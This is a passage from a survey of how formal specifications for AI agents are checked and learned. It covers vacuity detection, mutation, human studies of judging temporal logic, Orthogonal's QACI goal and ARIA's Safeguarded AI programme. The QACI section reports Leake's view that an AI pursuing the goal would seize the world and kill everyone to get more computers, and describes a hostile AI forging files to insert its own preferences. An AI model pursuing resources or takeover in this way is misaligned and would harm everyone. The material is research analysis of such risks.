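- Completeness is the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. A program produces the wrong outputs by altering the correct ones. An incomplete specification has false accepts.

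In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Automatic testing exposed the mistake, and changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed it by also requiring every common element to be in the result. The same evaluation revealed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human reviewers had missed.

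These measures depend on the tests. Somebody has to supply the correct outputs, and a specification that accepts all of them may still reject a valid output that nobody included. Lahiri adds that the altered outputs should resemble real mistakes by people and AI systems, which is hard to arrange.

### How well people judge specifications

Researchers often recommend temporal logic because, they say, people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three of them cited relevant social science, but none built it into their methods or tested the claim on people other than the authors.

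Siu and colleagues therefore ran a test with 62 people, some from formal-methods research groups and the rest from the general public. The formulas were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to "always" and "eventually" and has atoms about measured quantities such as distance. In a game on a grid, a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting the red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases out of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification that limited what blue could do, and there were three possible answers:

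- The specification is valid, because blue wins under every plan that satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because blue loses under some plan that satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because no plan satisfies it.

Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants were biased towards approving specifications. They were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they had found one winning plan. Unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the low scores, because translating the formula into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

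Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Greater familiarity was only weakly correlated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). These 13 were very confident, but no more so when they were right than when they were wrong. However, Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods seldom validate specifications by hand, and suggest that training in auditing, where the job is to find ways to break rules, might help more.

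Siu then worked with a new team that tried to make people examine the formulas more actively. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, gave 55 people a simpler game in which a blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps and keep away from red players. Participants answered "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50%. Two groups had to draw traces before answering. Answering "valid" required three traces that satisfied the specification and won, and answering "invalid" required one that satisfied it and lost.

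| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draws traces, with no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draws traces, and software rejects any that break the specification | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Without feedback, 34% of the traces people drew broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. Even when people drew traces correctly, three winning traces were little evidence that all the others would win. A single losing trace that satisfied the formula would show that the specification didn't guarantee a win, but the participant had to think of one. One person looked for such traces by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught, which is a good way to check any specification meant for an agent that searches widely.

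Programmers show the same bias with a more familiar notation. In an experiment reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are checkable statements about a function's output. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

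The biggest gap came from a function that, like Lahiri's example, returns the common elements of two lists. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it rejects some right answers. Even the correct assertion isn't very good, because it accepts an empty list for any input. It counted as correct because the study required only that an assertion never reject a right answer. Programmers also rated how complete each assertion was, but their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with how many bugs the assertion could detect.

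Explanations written by a language model didn't improve accuracy. When an explanation left out part of the assertion, people judged less accurately than with an exact explanation and were more confident than with none. These results count against a proposal in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* to have the model explain each of its formulas to people who don't know the logic. The work also considers drawing the formula as a timeline, which may help more because it shows behaviour.

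People do manage easier tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used an interface to write LTLf queries about what an agent does. They understood the results, but some ignored the constraints on what happens between the start and the end. Practice might also help. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer game in which a spell works only if a temporal formula is true of the trace so far, but it doesn't report whether players become better at reading formulas.

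### Consistency and realisability

Automatic checks can't determine what the author meant, but they can detect formulas that hardly anyone would mean. The disk agent's formula G(request → F grant), "every request is eventually granted", is a useful test case because it has two loopholes even if the request form stays open. The grant may come ten years later, and a single grant satisfies the formula for every earlier request. If a hundred colleagues ask for space, the agent can satisfy the formula by granting once after the last request.

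A consistency check looks for a trace that satisfies every formula in a set, and either returns one or reports that none exists. G(request → F grant) passes. Suppose a second author adds G ¬grant, "never grant anything". The two formulas still pass together, though they look contradictory, because a trace with no requests satisfies both. The check reports a contradiction only if someone also adds F request, "a request comes at some point".

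The same program can check the negation of a formula. If no trace satisfies the negation, the formula is true of every trace and so requires nothing of the agent. Consistency checks are an easy way to catch contradictions between authors of a long specification. But they find neither loophole, because a loophole makes a formula easier to satisfy.

Realisability is a stricter test, in which the program tries to synthesise a controller. The program also needs a list of the atoms the agent controls. If the agent has a winning strategy, the program returns one. Otherwise, it can return a strategy with which the environment defeats every agent.

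If colleagues control `request` and the agent controls `grant`, G(request → F grant) is realisable. One winning strategy is to grant at every step. An author who sees this strategy may notice that the formula allows unrequested grants.

Suppose the author then adds G(full → ¬grant), which forbids grants while the disk is full, and colleagues control whether the disk is full. The specification is still consistent, but it is no longer realisable, because a colleague can make one request and then keep the disk full forever. This counterexample shows the author that the specification needs an assumption such as G F ¬full, meaning that the disk never stays full forever. Under that assumption, the agent can wait for room and then grant the request.

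A realisability check detects specifications that no agent could satisfy, but the strategy that proves a specification achievable may be one its author would reject. The robot that blocked the obstacle in the maze had a realisable specification. The result also depends on the list of atoms the agent controls. If the author includes `request` by mistake, the version with the full disk passes without any assumption, because the agent can prevent all requests.

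### Vacuity detection

A model checker is a program that determines whether every trace a system can produce satisfies a formula. If not, it usually supplies a trace that breaks the formula. People tend to stop looking when the formula passes, but *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* warns that it can also pass because of a mistake in the formula or in the model of the system.

Vacuity detection starts from a system that satisfies the formula. It replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. If the system satisfies the harder formula too, the replaced part made no difference, and the program issues a warning. G(request → F grant) has two parts worth replacing:

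- Replacing F grant with "false" gives G ¬request, "nobody ever makes a request".
- Replacing request with "true" gives G F grant, "grants keep coming forever".

| System | G(request → F grant) | G ¬request | G F grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request form disabled, no grants | true | true | false | warning: grants make no difference |
| Form open, grants at every step | true | false | true | warning: requests make no difference |
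| Form open, grants only after a request | true | false | false | no warning |
| Grants the first request, then disables the form | true | false | false | no warning |

(A formula counts as true of a system if all of the system's traces satisfy it. In the rows with an open form, colleagues may make requests or not.)

The last row shows that an agent can avoid the warning with one honest grant, because the method detects only parts of the formula that never matter. It also doesn't detect the two loopholes. A system that waits ten years before granting anything gets the same result as one that grants immediately.

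Purandare and Somenzi write in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that Beer and colleagues introduced an efficient vacuity detection algorithm for a restricted set of formulas, and that Kupferman and Vardi extended it to more expressive ones. The computation required is modest. *LASA* (2025), which applies vacuity detection to hardware security properties written with a language model, cites the theorem that detection takes at most roughly the time of one model-checking run multiplied by the length of the formula. Deciding whether part of a formula affects the result can be much harder if that part occurs several times. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) think vacuity detection should accompany every model-checking run.

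Someone still has to interpret the warning, because the agent may have disabled the form, or the person who modelled the system may have forgotten that colleagues can make requests. The check also needs a model of the system, which may not exist yet when an author writes the goal. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* develops checks that need only the formulas. For example, if a specification contains both G F grant and G(request → F grant), the second formula adds nothing, because if grants keep occurring forever, one will follow every request. The author probably meant something stronger by one of them.

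### Mutation and coverage

Lahiri's completeness measure can be applied to traces by altering an acceptable trace and counting how many of the altered versions the formula rejects. Such alterations are called mutations. Take a day on which the agent handles two requests properly:

| Change | Trace | G(request → F grant) |
|---|---|---|
| None | request, grant, request, grant | true |
| Remove the last grant | request, grant, request, nothing | false |
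| Remove the first grant | request, nothing, request, grant | true |
| Delay the last grant | request, grant, request, nothing, nothing, nothing, grant | true |
| Add a grant nobody asked for | grant, request, grant, request, grant | true |

The formula rejects only one of the four mutations. The three it accepts reveal both loopholes and the missing rule about unrequested grants, so mutation works much better here than the earlier checks.

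The score of 25% may be too low. A short delay may be fine, and the owner may not care about an extra grant, in which case the formula should accept them. Somebody has to decide which mutations are really wrong. The score can also be too high, because the method finds only the kinds of mistake it can generate. If the program that produces the mutations only removes the last grant, the formula scores 100%.

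Coverage applies mutation to the system instead of the formula. It takes a system that satisfies the formula, changes one part at a time, and checks whether the formula becomes false. It then lists the parts that can change without making the formula false. For the disk agent, the list would include how long it waits before granting and which files it deletes to make room. This is the closest an automatic check comes to revealing side effects. But the list contains only things in the model, and for a narrow goal it will be very long, because the formula is supposed to leave most of the system's behavior unconstrained.

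### Example traces

A program can also generate traces that satisfy the formula and show them to the person who wrote it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used a tool called STL Debugger while writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations. The user writes a formula, looks at examples of what it allows, often notices a difference from what they intended, and revises the formula. The researchers found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

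How much an author learns from an example trace depends on which trace is shown. The shortest trace that satisfies G(request → F grant) contains no requests, so it tells the author almost nothing. Research on vacuity offers a better choice, the "interesting witness", which here is a trace that satisfies the formula and contains a request. But a witness such as "request, grant" wouldn't reveal a problem either. The trace "request, request, grant" would make the author reconsider the formula, because one grant answers both requests, but nothing in the formula identifies this trace as the one to show.

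Hurley and colleagues suggest showing traces that only just satisfy the formula, since STL can measure how narrowly a trace satisfies it. Another approach is to compare the formula with a different plausible translation of the same English requirement. *LTLGuard* found that one requirement can have several such translations that aren't equivalent. A trace that satisfies one translation and violates another shows the formula's author where they differ.

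### Learning the formula from a person's judgments

If a person can choose between two formulas by judging one trace, a program can keep asking about traces until only one meaning is left. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, does this for ordinary programs. A language model writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which they disagree. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask the user whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep duplicates.

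Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, apply the idea to LTLf. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. The person labels about ten traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels, starting with the smallest. The smallest formula becomes the hypothesis.
3. The program picks a rival formula from the list and searches for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If there is no such trace, the two are equivalent and it drops the rival.
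4. Otherwise the person labels the trace, and the program removes every formula that disagrees with the label. If that removes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has no rivals left.

Suppose three formulas about requests remain, the last of which means that each request gets a grant before the next request:

| Trace | F grant | G(request → F grant) | G(request → X(¬request U grant)) | Owner's label |
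|---|---|---|---|---|
| grant, request | true | false | false | unacceptable |
| request, request, grant | true | true | false | unacceptable |

The first label removes F grant, and the second removes G(request → F grant) because of its loophole. In a very similar example from Roy and Huang, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next, and the user rejects the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver". The program needed 20 labels to find the right formula, or 16 when the user also gave a hint in words.

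The remaining formula still isn't what the disk owner wants, because it rejects "request, request, grant, grant", where two colleagues ask and both get space. If the owner labels that trace acceptable, this rules out the last of the three formulas, and the program has to try larger ones. If any number of requests may be waiting at once, no LTLf formula over `request` and `grant` can require a separate grant for each, because that means counting without limit. The owner could add separate atoms for each colleague, but the program won't suggest this. Roy and Huang prove that their method finds the intended formula only if it is among those the program lists.

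They tested the method on 36 formulas, including G(a → F b), and ran it five times on each. For 20 of the formulas, the traces could be any sequence of events. For the other 16, the traces had to be possible in a simulated environment such as an office or a taxi service. Another version of the method compared the hypothesis with only three rivals per round and stopped if none of them led to a question.

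| | Any trace | Traces possible in an environment |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, comparing all rivals | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Average number of labels, comparing all rivals | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Successful runs, comparing three rivals per round | 64 to 100 of 100 | 40 to 64 of 80 |

In the bottom row, the result depends on which rivals the program compares first. Runs failed when all three rivals were just rewritings of the hypothesis. In the environments, 300 random traces exposed only 21 of 135 wrong formulas. A wrong formula can agree with the right one on nearly every random trace, but an agent that searches may still find one where they differ.

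When the program used a correct hint to narrow its search, it needed up to 16% fewer labels. Incorrect hints used this way reduced the success rate to between 54% and 74%, even when the program compared all rivals. Using hints only to decide which rivals to compare first is safer, because the full comparison then succeeded even with incorrect hints.

The formulas have to be small. For formulas with seven operators and atoms, the program generated up to 5.1 million candidates and took about 8 seconds. When the size limit was raised by one step, a single run generated 31.4 million candidates and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. Roy and Huang also set the limit knowing the size of the right formula, which a real user wouldn't know.

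### Are traces easier to judge than formulas?

Someone who judges a formula has to consider every trace it allows, and Hurley and colleagues' participants often failed to think of the one that mattered. With distinguishing traces, the program does that search, and a person who knows their own goal only has to say whether one particular course of events is acceptable, which doesn't require knowing the logic.

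The evidence from studies with people is encouraging but thin. Lahiri reports a study in which TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that 15 professional developers evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud study, programmers had worked through a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) tested a related approach, which infers specifications from people's demonstrations of where objects should go. Participants said that the specifications they had written themselves differed from what they intended. On 12 formulas used for comparison, the inferred specifications scored between 0.74 and 1, and the written ones between 0 and 0.86.

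In Roy and Huang's experiments, the "person" was a program that knew the right formula and never made a mistake, so the results don't settle the question. They leave a study with real people to future work. One wrong label permanently removes the intended formula. If someone labels each trace correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting 16 labels right is only 44%. With 99% accuracy per label, the chance is 85%. A practical version would have to tolerate some wrong labels, perhaps by repeating questions.

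The approval bias might also affect how people judge traces against their own goals. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and found that people were worse at noticing that a trace broke a formula than at confirming that it satisfied one. Judging a trace against your own goal is different and probably easier, but people may still approve a trace that looks roughly right. The program would then learn a formula that is too permissive. People may also have no settled opinion about an odd case. TiCoder lets them leave the answer undefined, while Roy and Huang's method requires a yes or a no.

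Finally, a person can judge only what the trace shows. If the trace lists only `request` and `grant`, the owner will approve it even when the agent makes room by deleting the thesis.

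## Formal goals and safety specifications for very capable AI

The disk owner can look at an odd trace and correct the formula. Such corrections are harder if the agent is much more capable than the people who specify its goal, because they may not understand its plans and may not get a second attempt. Two research programmes try to make such an AI safe with a formal statement about the world. Orthogonal, a European non-profit, wants to write the AI's entire goal in mathematics. Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI want to specify only what must not happen, and to have a program check a proof that the AI will avoid it.

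### A goal made only of mathematics

Orthogonal, which Tamsin Leake co-founded in 2023, calls its approach formal-goal alignment. The goal is defined mathematically, so it contains no terms like "carbon" that could lose their meaning in an ontological crisis, when the AI replaces its model of the world. Mathematical facts, such as 7 being prime, stay true whatever the AI learns about physics.

The hard part is to write a mathematical goal that has anything to do with what people want. Orthogonal's main candidate is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, which *the QACI alignment plan* says to pronounce "quashy". It defines what a certain person would have written if someone had asked them to rate the AI's possible actions. The definitions come from Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, and Leake explains the reasons for them in a companion dialogue.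 The plan is roughly this:

1. Before anyone starts the AI, a person creates a very large random file, q, on a computer and reads it straight away.
2. If q turns out to contain a question, the person has about a week to write an answer and save it in another file. In reality q is random, so there is nothing to answer.
3. A formula defines the answer that would have appeared if q had contained the request "return a good scoring of actions".
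4. That answer is itself a piece of mathematics, which gives each possible action a score from 0 to 1. The AI looks for an action with a high score, returns it and halts. The action could be a Linux command, which a computer then runs.

Leake expects the single action to build and start a better AI.

### Finding the file and reading the answer

Because the formula can't contain a phrase like "the computer in our office", it covers every universe that a universal quantum computer could simulate. Leake and Persson assume that ours is one of them. Each universe has a starting state, α, and a distribution over later states. These states include the world at the moment when q was on the person's disk.

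The definition locates that state using pairs of programs. Program f splits a state of the world into a file and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ. Program g recombines the two and can substitute a different file of the same length. Suppose the whole world is the eight bits 00101110, and q is 101. One suitable f takes out the third, fourth and fifth bits and leaves the rest as τ. Given τ and the file 011, g then produces 00011110, which is the same world with a different file in it.

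A random three-bit file matches any given place with a probability of one in eight, but several gigabytes of random data are very unlikely to occur twice. A program that contains a copy of q could still falsely locate it in every state. The definition therefore gives little weight to programs with long descriptions. It also gives less weight to slow programs and to altered worlds that share little of their past with the original. For each pair of programs, only the states nearest in time count.

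The result is a set of weighted locations. A location, γ, is a function that takes a file and returns a world containing it. So γ(q) is the real world, and γ(q′) is the world as it would have been with the question q′ in place of q.

The same kind of search then looks for an answer in the future of γ(q′). Without further conditions, it would pick up whatever data is easiest to find, so a genuine answer must begin with a signature computed from both the answer and the question. The signature is 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes. Leake and Persson require that people be able to compute it but that the AI and the search programs not be able to, since a program that could compute signatures could "find" any answer anywhere. They suggest using a signature that requires a quantum computer and restricting the AI to an ordinary one.

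A week may not be long enough to decide how to rate every action, so the answer can refer to the answer to a further question. That question might be a note containing the work so far. The person in the formula then gets another week, starting from the same world but with the note in place of q. Leake regards this as a way to implement "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

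### The main formula

Leake and Persson haven't settled how to combine the scores from different locations. If one simply averages them, the goal is:

> Score(a) = Σ Ω(α) · K(ξ) · L(γ₁) · L(γ₂) · L(γ_q) · N(u) · u(a)

The sum covers every combination of α, ξ, γ₁, γ₂, γ_q and u in which the file μ₂ comes later than q.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | an action the AI could return, written as a string of bits |
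| α and Ω(α) | a possible starting state of the universe, and its weight |
| ξ and K(ξ) | information that all the searches can share, such as how to read a certain laptop's memory, and its weight, which is higher for simpler information |
| γ₁ and L(γ₁) | a location for μ₁, a large file that people make before q, and the weight of that location |
| γ₂ and L(γ₂) | the same for μ₂, a file that people make after q but before they start the AI |
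| γ_q and L(γ_q) | a location for q in the future of μ₁, and its weight |
| u and N(u) | a scoring function that an answer might define, and its share of all the scoring functions found from that location of q |
| u(a) | the score from 0 to 1 that u gives to action a |

The files μ₁ and μ₂ help identify our world and could include the AI's code, a language model and a copy of Wikipedia. The shares N(u) add up to 1 for each location where the search finds any usable answer, so a location doesn't lose weight because its answer was hard to find.

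### Whether it finds the right file

The formula's terms have fixed meanings, but the grounding problem remains in another form. The goal is right only if most of the weight falls on the real q and on the person who made it. This is a domain assumption, and it includes the assumption that a quantum computer could simulate our universe.

Leake distinguishes accidental errors from hostile ones. An accidental error finds some random data in the wrong place, and Leake hopes that many such errors will average out. A hostile error happens when another AI, on Earth or elsewhere, produces fake files so that its own preferences get into the sum. Some invented numbers show what averaging can and can't do:

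| Action | The person's score (weight 0.5) | Random errors (weight 0.3) | Hostile score (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for people | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Slightly worse for people, good for the attacker | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Disastrous for people, good for the attacker | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |

The attacker changes which action wins but can't get the disaster chosen. No scoring function can give more than 1, so the attacker would need nearly as much weight as the person to do that. But nobody knows the real weights. One open problem Leake lists is whether an alien AI could forge any file by trying all possible files in different branches of a quantum universe. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule called Rose, which is meant to resist threats.

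### Whether anyone can compute it

In response to the objection that the formula requires simulating entire universes, Leake argues that the AI only has to guess well, just as people can reasonably guess what a friend is thinking without simulating everything since the Big Bang. *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) adds that a very capable AI will learn what people value anyway, so the formula only needs to point to those values.

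This answers the objection as stated, since a definition can guide an agent even if nobody can evaluate it exactly. But nobody can calculate the score of an action the AI proposes, so nobody can confirm that its guess was good or reward it in training for a better one. The usual ways of testing a specification fail too. A prover can expose a loophole in a short theorem, but nobody can run this formula to see which actions it favours. According to *The formal goal is a pointer*, if the formula doesn't point to human values, the AI will maximise whatever it does point to.

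The AI also has a reason to get more computers, which would improve its guesses. Leake says that, given the chance, the AI would take over the world and kill everyone to get them. People would therefore have to confine the AI so strictly that its one action is its only way to affect anything. Leake considers such confinement easier than making an AI safe in every respect, but leaves the method for later work.

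### Whether the answers deserve to be followed

An AI that can question people has a reason to choose questions that push them towards convenient answers. In QACI, the first question is fixed, and the week a person spends answering it comes before the AI exists. An action's true score is therefore a mathematical fact that the AI cannot change.

An accident during the week could still stop the person from answering. If the chance of this is 1% each week, the chance of getting through 100 weeks is only 37%. Leake proposes asking several versions of the person at each step and letting later ones ignore any that failed. With three versions and independent accidents, the chance of getting through rises to 99.99%. However, the three versions share the same prejudices and blind spots, so they can all make the same mistake. Leake also has no solution yet if somebody launches a dangerous AI during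 the hypothetical week.

In the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*, a commenter asked whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lacked good values or had them and made mistakes. QACI would need to rule out both kinds of failure. The post's author was 60% confident that nearly everyone, including those two, would converge on much the same values if they reasoned well enough. If not, it would matter a great deal who answered, but the author took comfort in the altruism of alignment researchers, the likely candidates. The commenter replied that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed. The commenter wouldn't trust even their own extrapolated values, since power over the universe might change a person, and suggested pointing the AI to a carefully designed social process instead of any individual's reflection.

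The same commenter objected that philosophers haven't settled how to act under uncertainty between moral theories. The author agreed that the problem is very hard, but expected an AI with the right pointer to handle it better than people can. That reply assumes people would endorse the AI's method. In QACI, the person can think about the problem for as many hypothetical weeks as they like, but this gives them no new way to settle it.

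So QACI only points to human judgment, as Leake intends. In Leake's view, a sensible person would ask for everyone to be able to go on reflecting on their values, rather than answer with a fixed list of wishes. The mathematics specifies whose judgment counts and keeps the AI from influencing it, but doesn't improve that judgment.

When it launched, Orthogonal expected significant progress within "months to years". As of March 2026, Leake still identified as its head of research. Orthogonal's published work on QACI consists of definitions and arguments, and doesn't include an AI that pursues the goal. This omission is partly deliberate, because Leake thinks publishing a way to make an AI pursue a formal goal would be dangerous.

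### What guaranteed safe AI would prove

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and co-authors, describes the other approach. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has put £59 million into developing these ideas. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page about the projects it funds, each proof should show that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification." The controller chooses the actions. The statement to be proved has the same form as Zave and Jackson's E, S ⊢ R, with the world model in place of the domain assumptions.

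The specification usually involves probabilities. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If an old disk has a 1% chance of failing this year anyway, the agent shouldn't have to eliminate the risk to the thesis, but it must not add much to it. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints likewise held the agent responsible only for new violations.

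One kind of proof that Ammann mentions uses a supermartingale, a quantity whose average never increases. Suppose a robot starts at position 1 in a corridor, with its dock at position 0 and a staircase at position 10. It stops if it reaches the dock. In the world model, each step takes it towards the dock with probability 2/3 and towards the stairs with probability 1/3. The certificate is the function V(x) = 2ˣ⁻¹⁰, which equals 1 at the stairs and 1/512 at position 1.

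A step towards the dock halves V and a step towards the stairs doubles it, so the average after a step is (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2) V(x) = V(x). The average of V therefore stays at 1/512. If the robot reaches the stairs with probability p, the average is at least p, so p is at most 1/512, or about 0.2%.

Checking this takes one line of arithmetic, no matter how long it took to find V. As with Lean proofs, an AI can do the search while people trust only the checker. A fixed checker also avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

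But the guarantee is only about the model, so the proof stays valid even if the real robot behaves differently. If the floor is wet and the robot steps towards the stairs half the time, its real chance of reaching them is 10%, about 50 times the proved limit.

### Why forbidding harm may be easier

A safety specification can err on the side of caution. If nobody is sure where the stairs begin, the specification can forbid everything beyond position 7. The robot then avoids some harmless places, but the error doesn't make anyone less safe. An agent that maximises a goal looks for the highest-scoring outcome, and if the formula is wrong somewhere, that outcome may well be where the error is largest. With a limit on harm, the agent gains nothing from lowering the risk further once the risk is below the limit.

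The specification also omits the AI's purpose. Its limit compares the agent with doing nothing, so an inactive agent always meets it, and someone has to specify useful performance separately. If the list of harms is incomplete, the agent may cause a harm that isn't on it, as the disk agent did when it kept the thesis but deleted the photographs.

*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* suggests showing people simulated consequences of the AI's plans, solely to find safety properties missing from the specification. The AI isn't optimizing for their approval, so it lacks the usual incentive to produce plans that merely look good, which seems an advantage over training an AI on human ratings. But people must still notice what is wrong, and they tend to approve specifications too readily.

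### Can anyone model the world and define harm?

Critics such as Andrew Dickson argue that neither the world model nor the definition of harm can be good enough for the dangers people worry about most. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, the model would have to predict its effects on human bodies. A proof that an AI's messages won't manipulate anyone would need a model of human minds and a definition of manipulation that excludes ordinary persuasion. Even with good models, somebody would have to measure the present state of the world accurately enough to apply them.

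One reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact. The researchers ARIA funds want models that "soundly over approximate" reality, meaning they allow everything that can happen and perhaps more. For Jackson's lift, whose motor stops 8.25 inches below the floor, a model could let the car rise any distance from 7 to 11 inches instead of exactly 8. The proof then shows that the car stops between 1.25 inches too low and 2.75 inches too high. This guarantee is weaker, but it still holds after the wear that made the car rise 10 inches.

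An engineer can measure the range for a lift, but for manipulation, a model wide enough to be sure of including reality would probably include the harm too, in which case no proof would be possible. The AI would then have to refuse the task. This is safe as far as this AI is concerned, but people who want the task done could turn to another AI that doesn't need a proof.

Ammann proposes checking at run time whether observations still fit the model, and switching to a simpler backup controller if they don't. This would help on the wet floor, where the robot's first few steps might reveal the problem, but not in cases where the first sign of the error is the harm.

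On defining harm, Ammann leaves the acceptable level of risk to the people it affects, and the programme funds research on how groups can make such choices. She also accepts that faster proving means people must place more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that show them edge cases and counterexamples. These replies make the method more credible for machines and software, but the critics still seem to have the better argument about an AI that acts freely in society.

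### The Safeguarded AI programme since 2024

ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AIs, with numerical guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. It hoped successful examples would create a consensus for using powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

It set aside £18 million for an organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, then cancelled the award in 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the required abilities. The money went to an open-source toolkit for writing models and specifications and checking proofs.

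In 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. It said the speed of AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous general-purpose AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her new thesis, published in May, Ammann calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and aims to make society more resilient instead.

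ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to the critics' arguments. But those arguments are weakest in the programme's new area, because a model of a program needs to describe only the code and the hardware it runs on, and many of the properties that matter have precise definitions.

The main obstacle in this area has been labor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI is greatly reducing that labor. A benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and required them to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Today's models would surely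 do better, but the benchmark supplied the specifications, so these figures don't measure how well a model can write one.

The call offers £20 million and accepts part of the critics' case, warning that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions may fail in use. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

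By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It has since opened the call to further proposals, which it reviews every quarter. The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork. It has funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, and a team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

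Even with complete success, the proofs would cover only attacks that work purely by sending data to a system. They exclude attacks that rely on tricking employees, badly configured systems or compromised suppliers. According to the estimate in ARIA's call, purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the global cost of cyberattacks.
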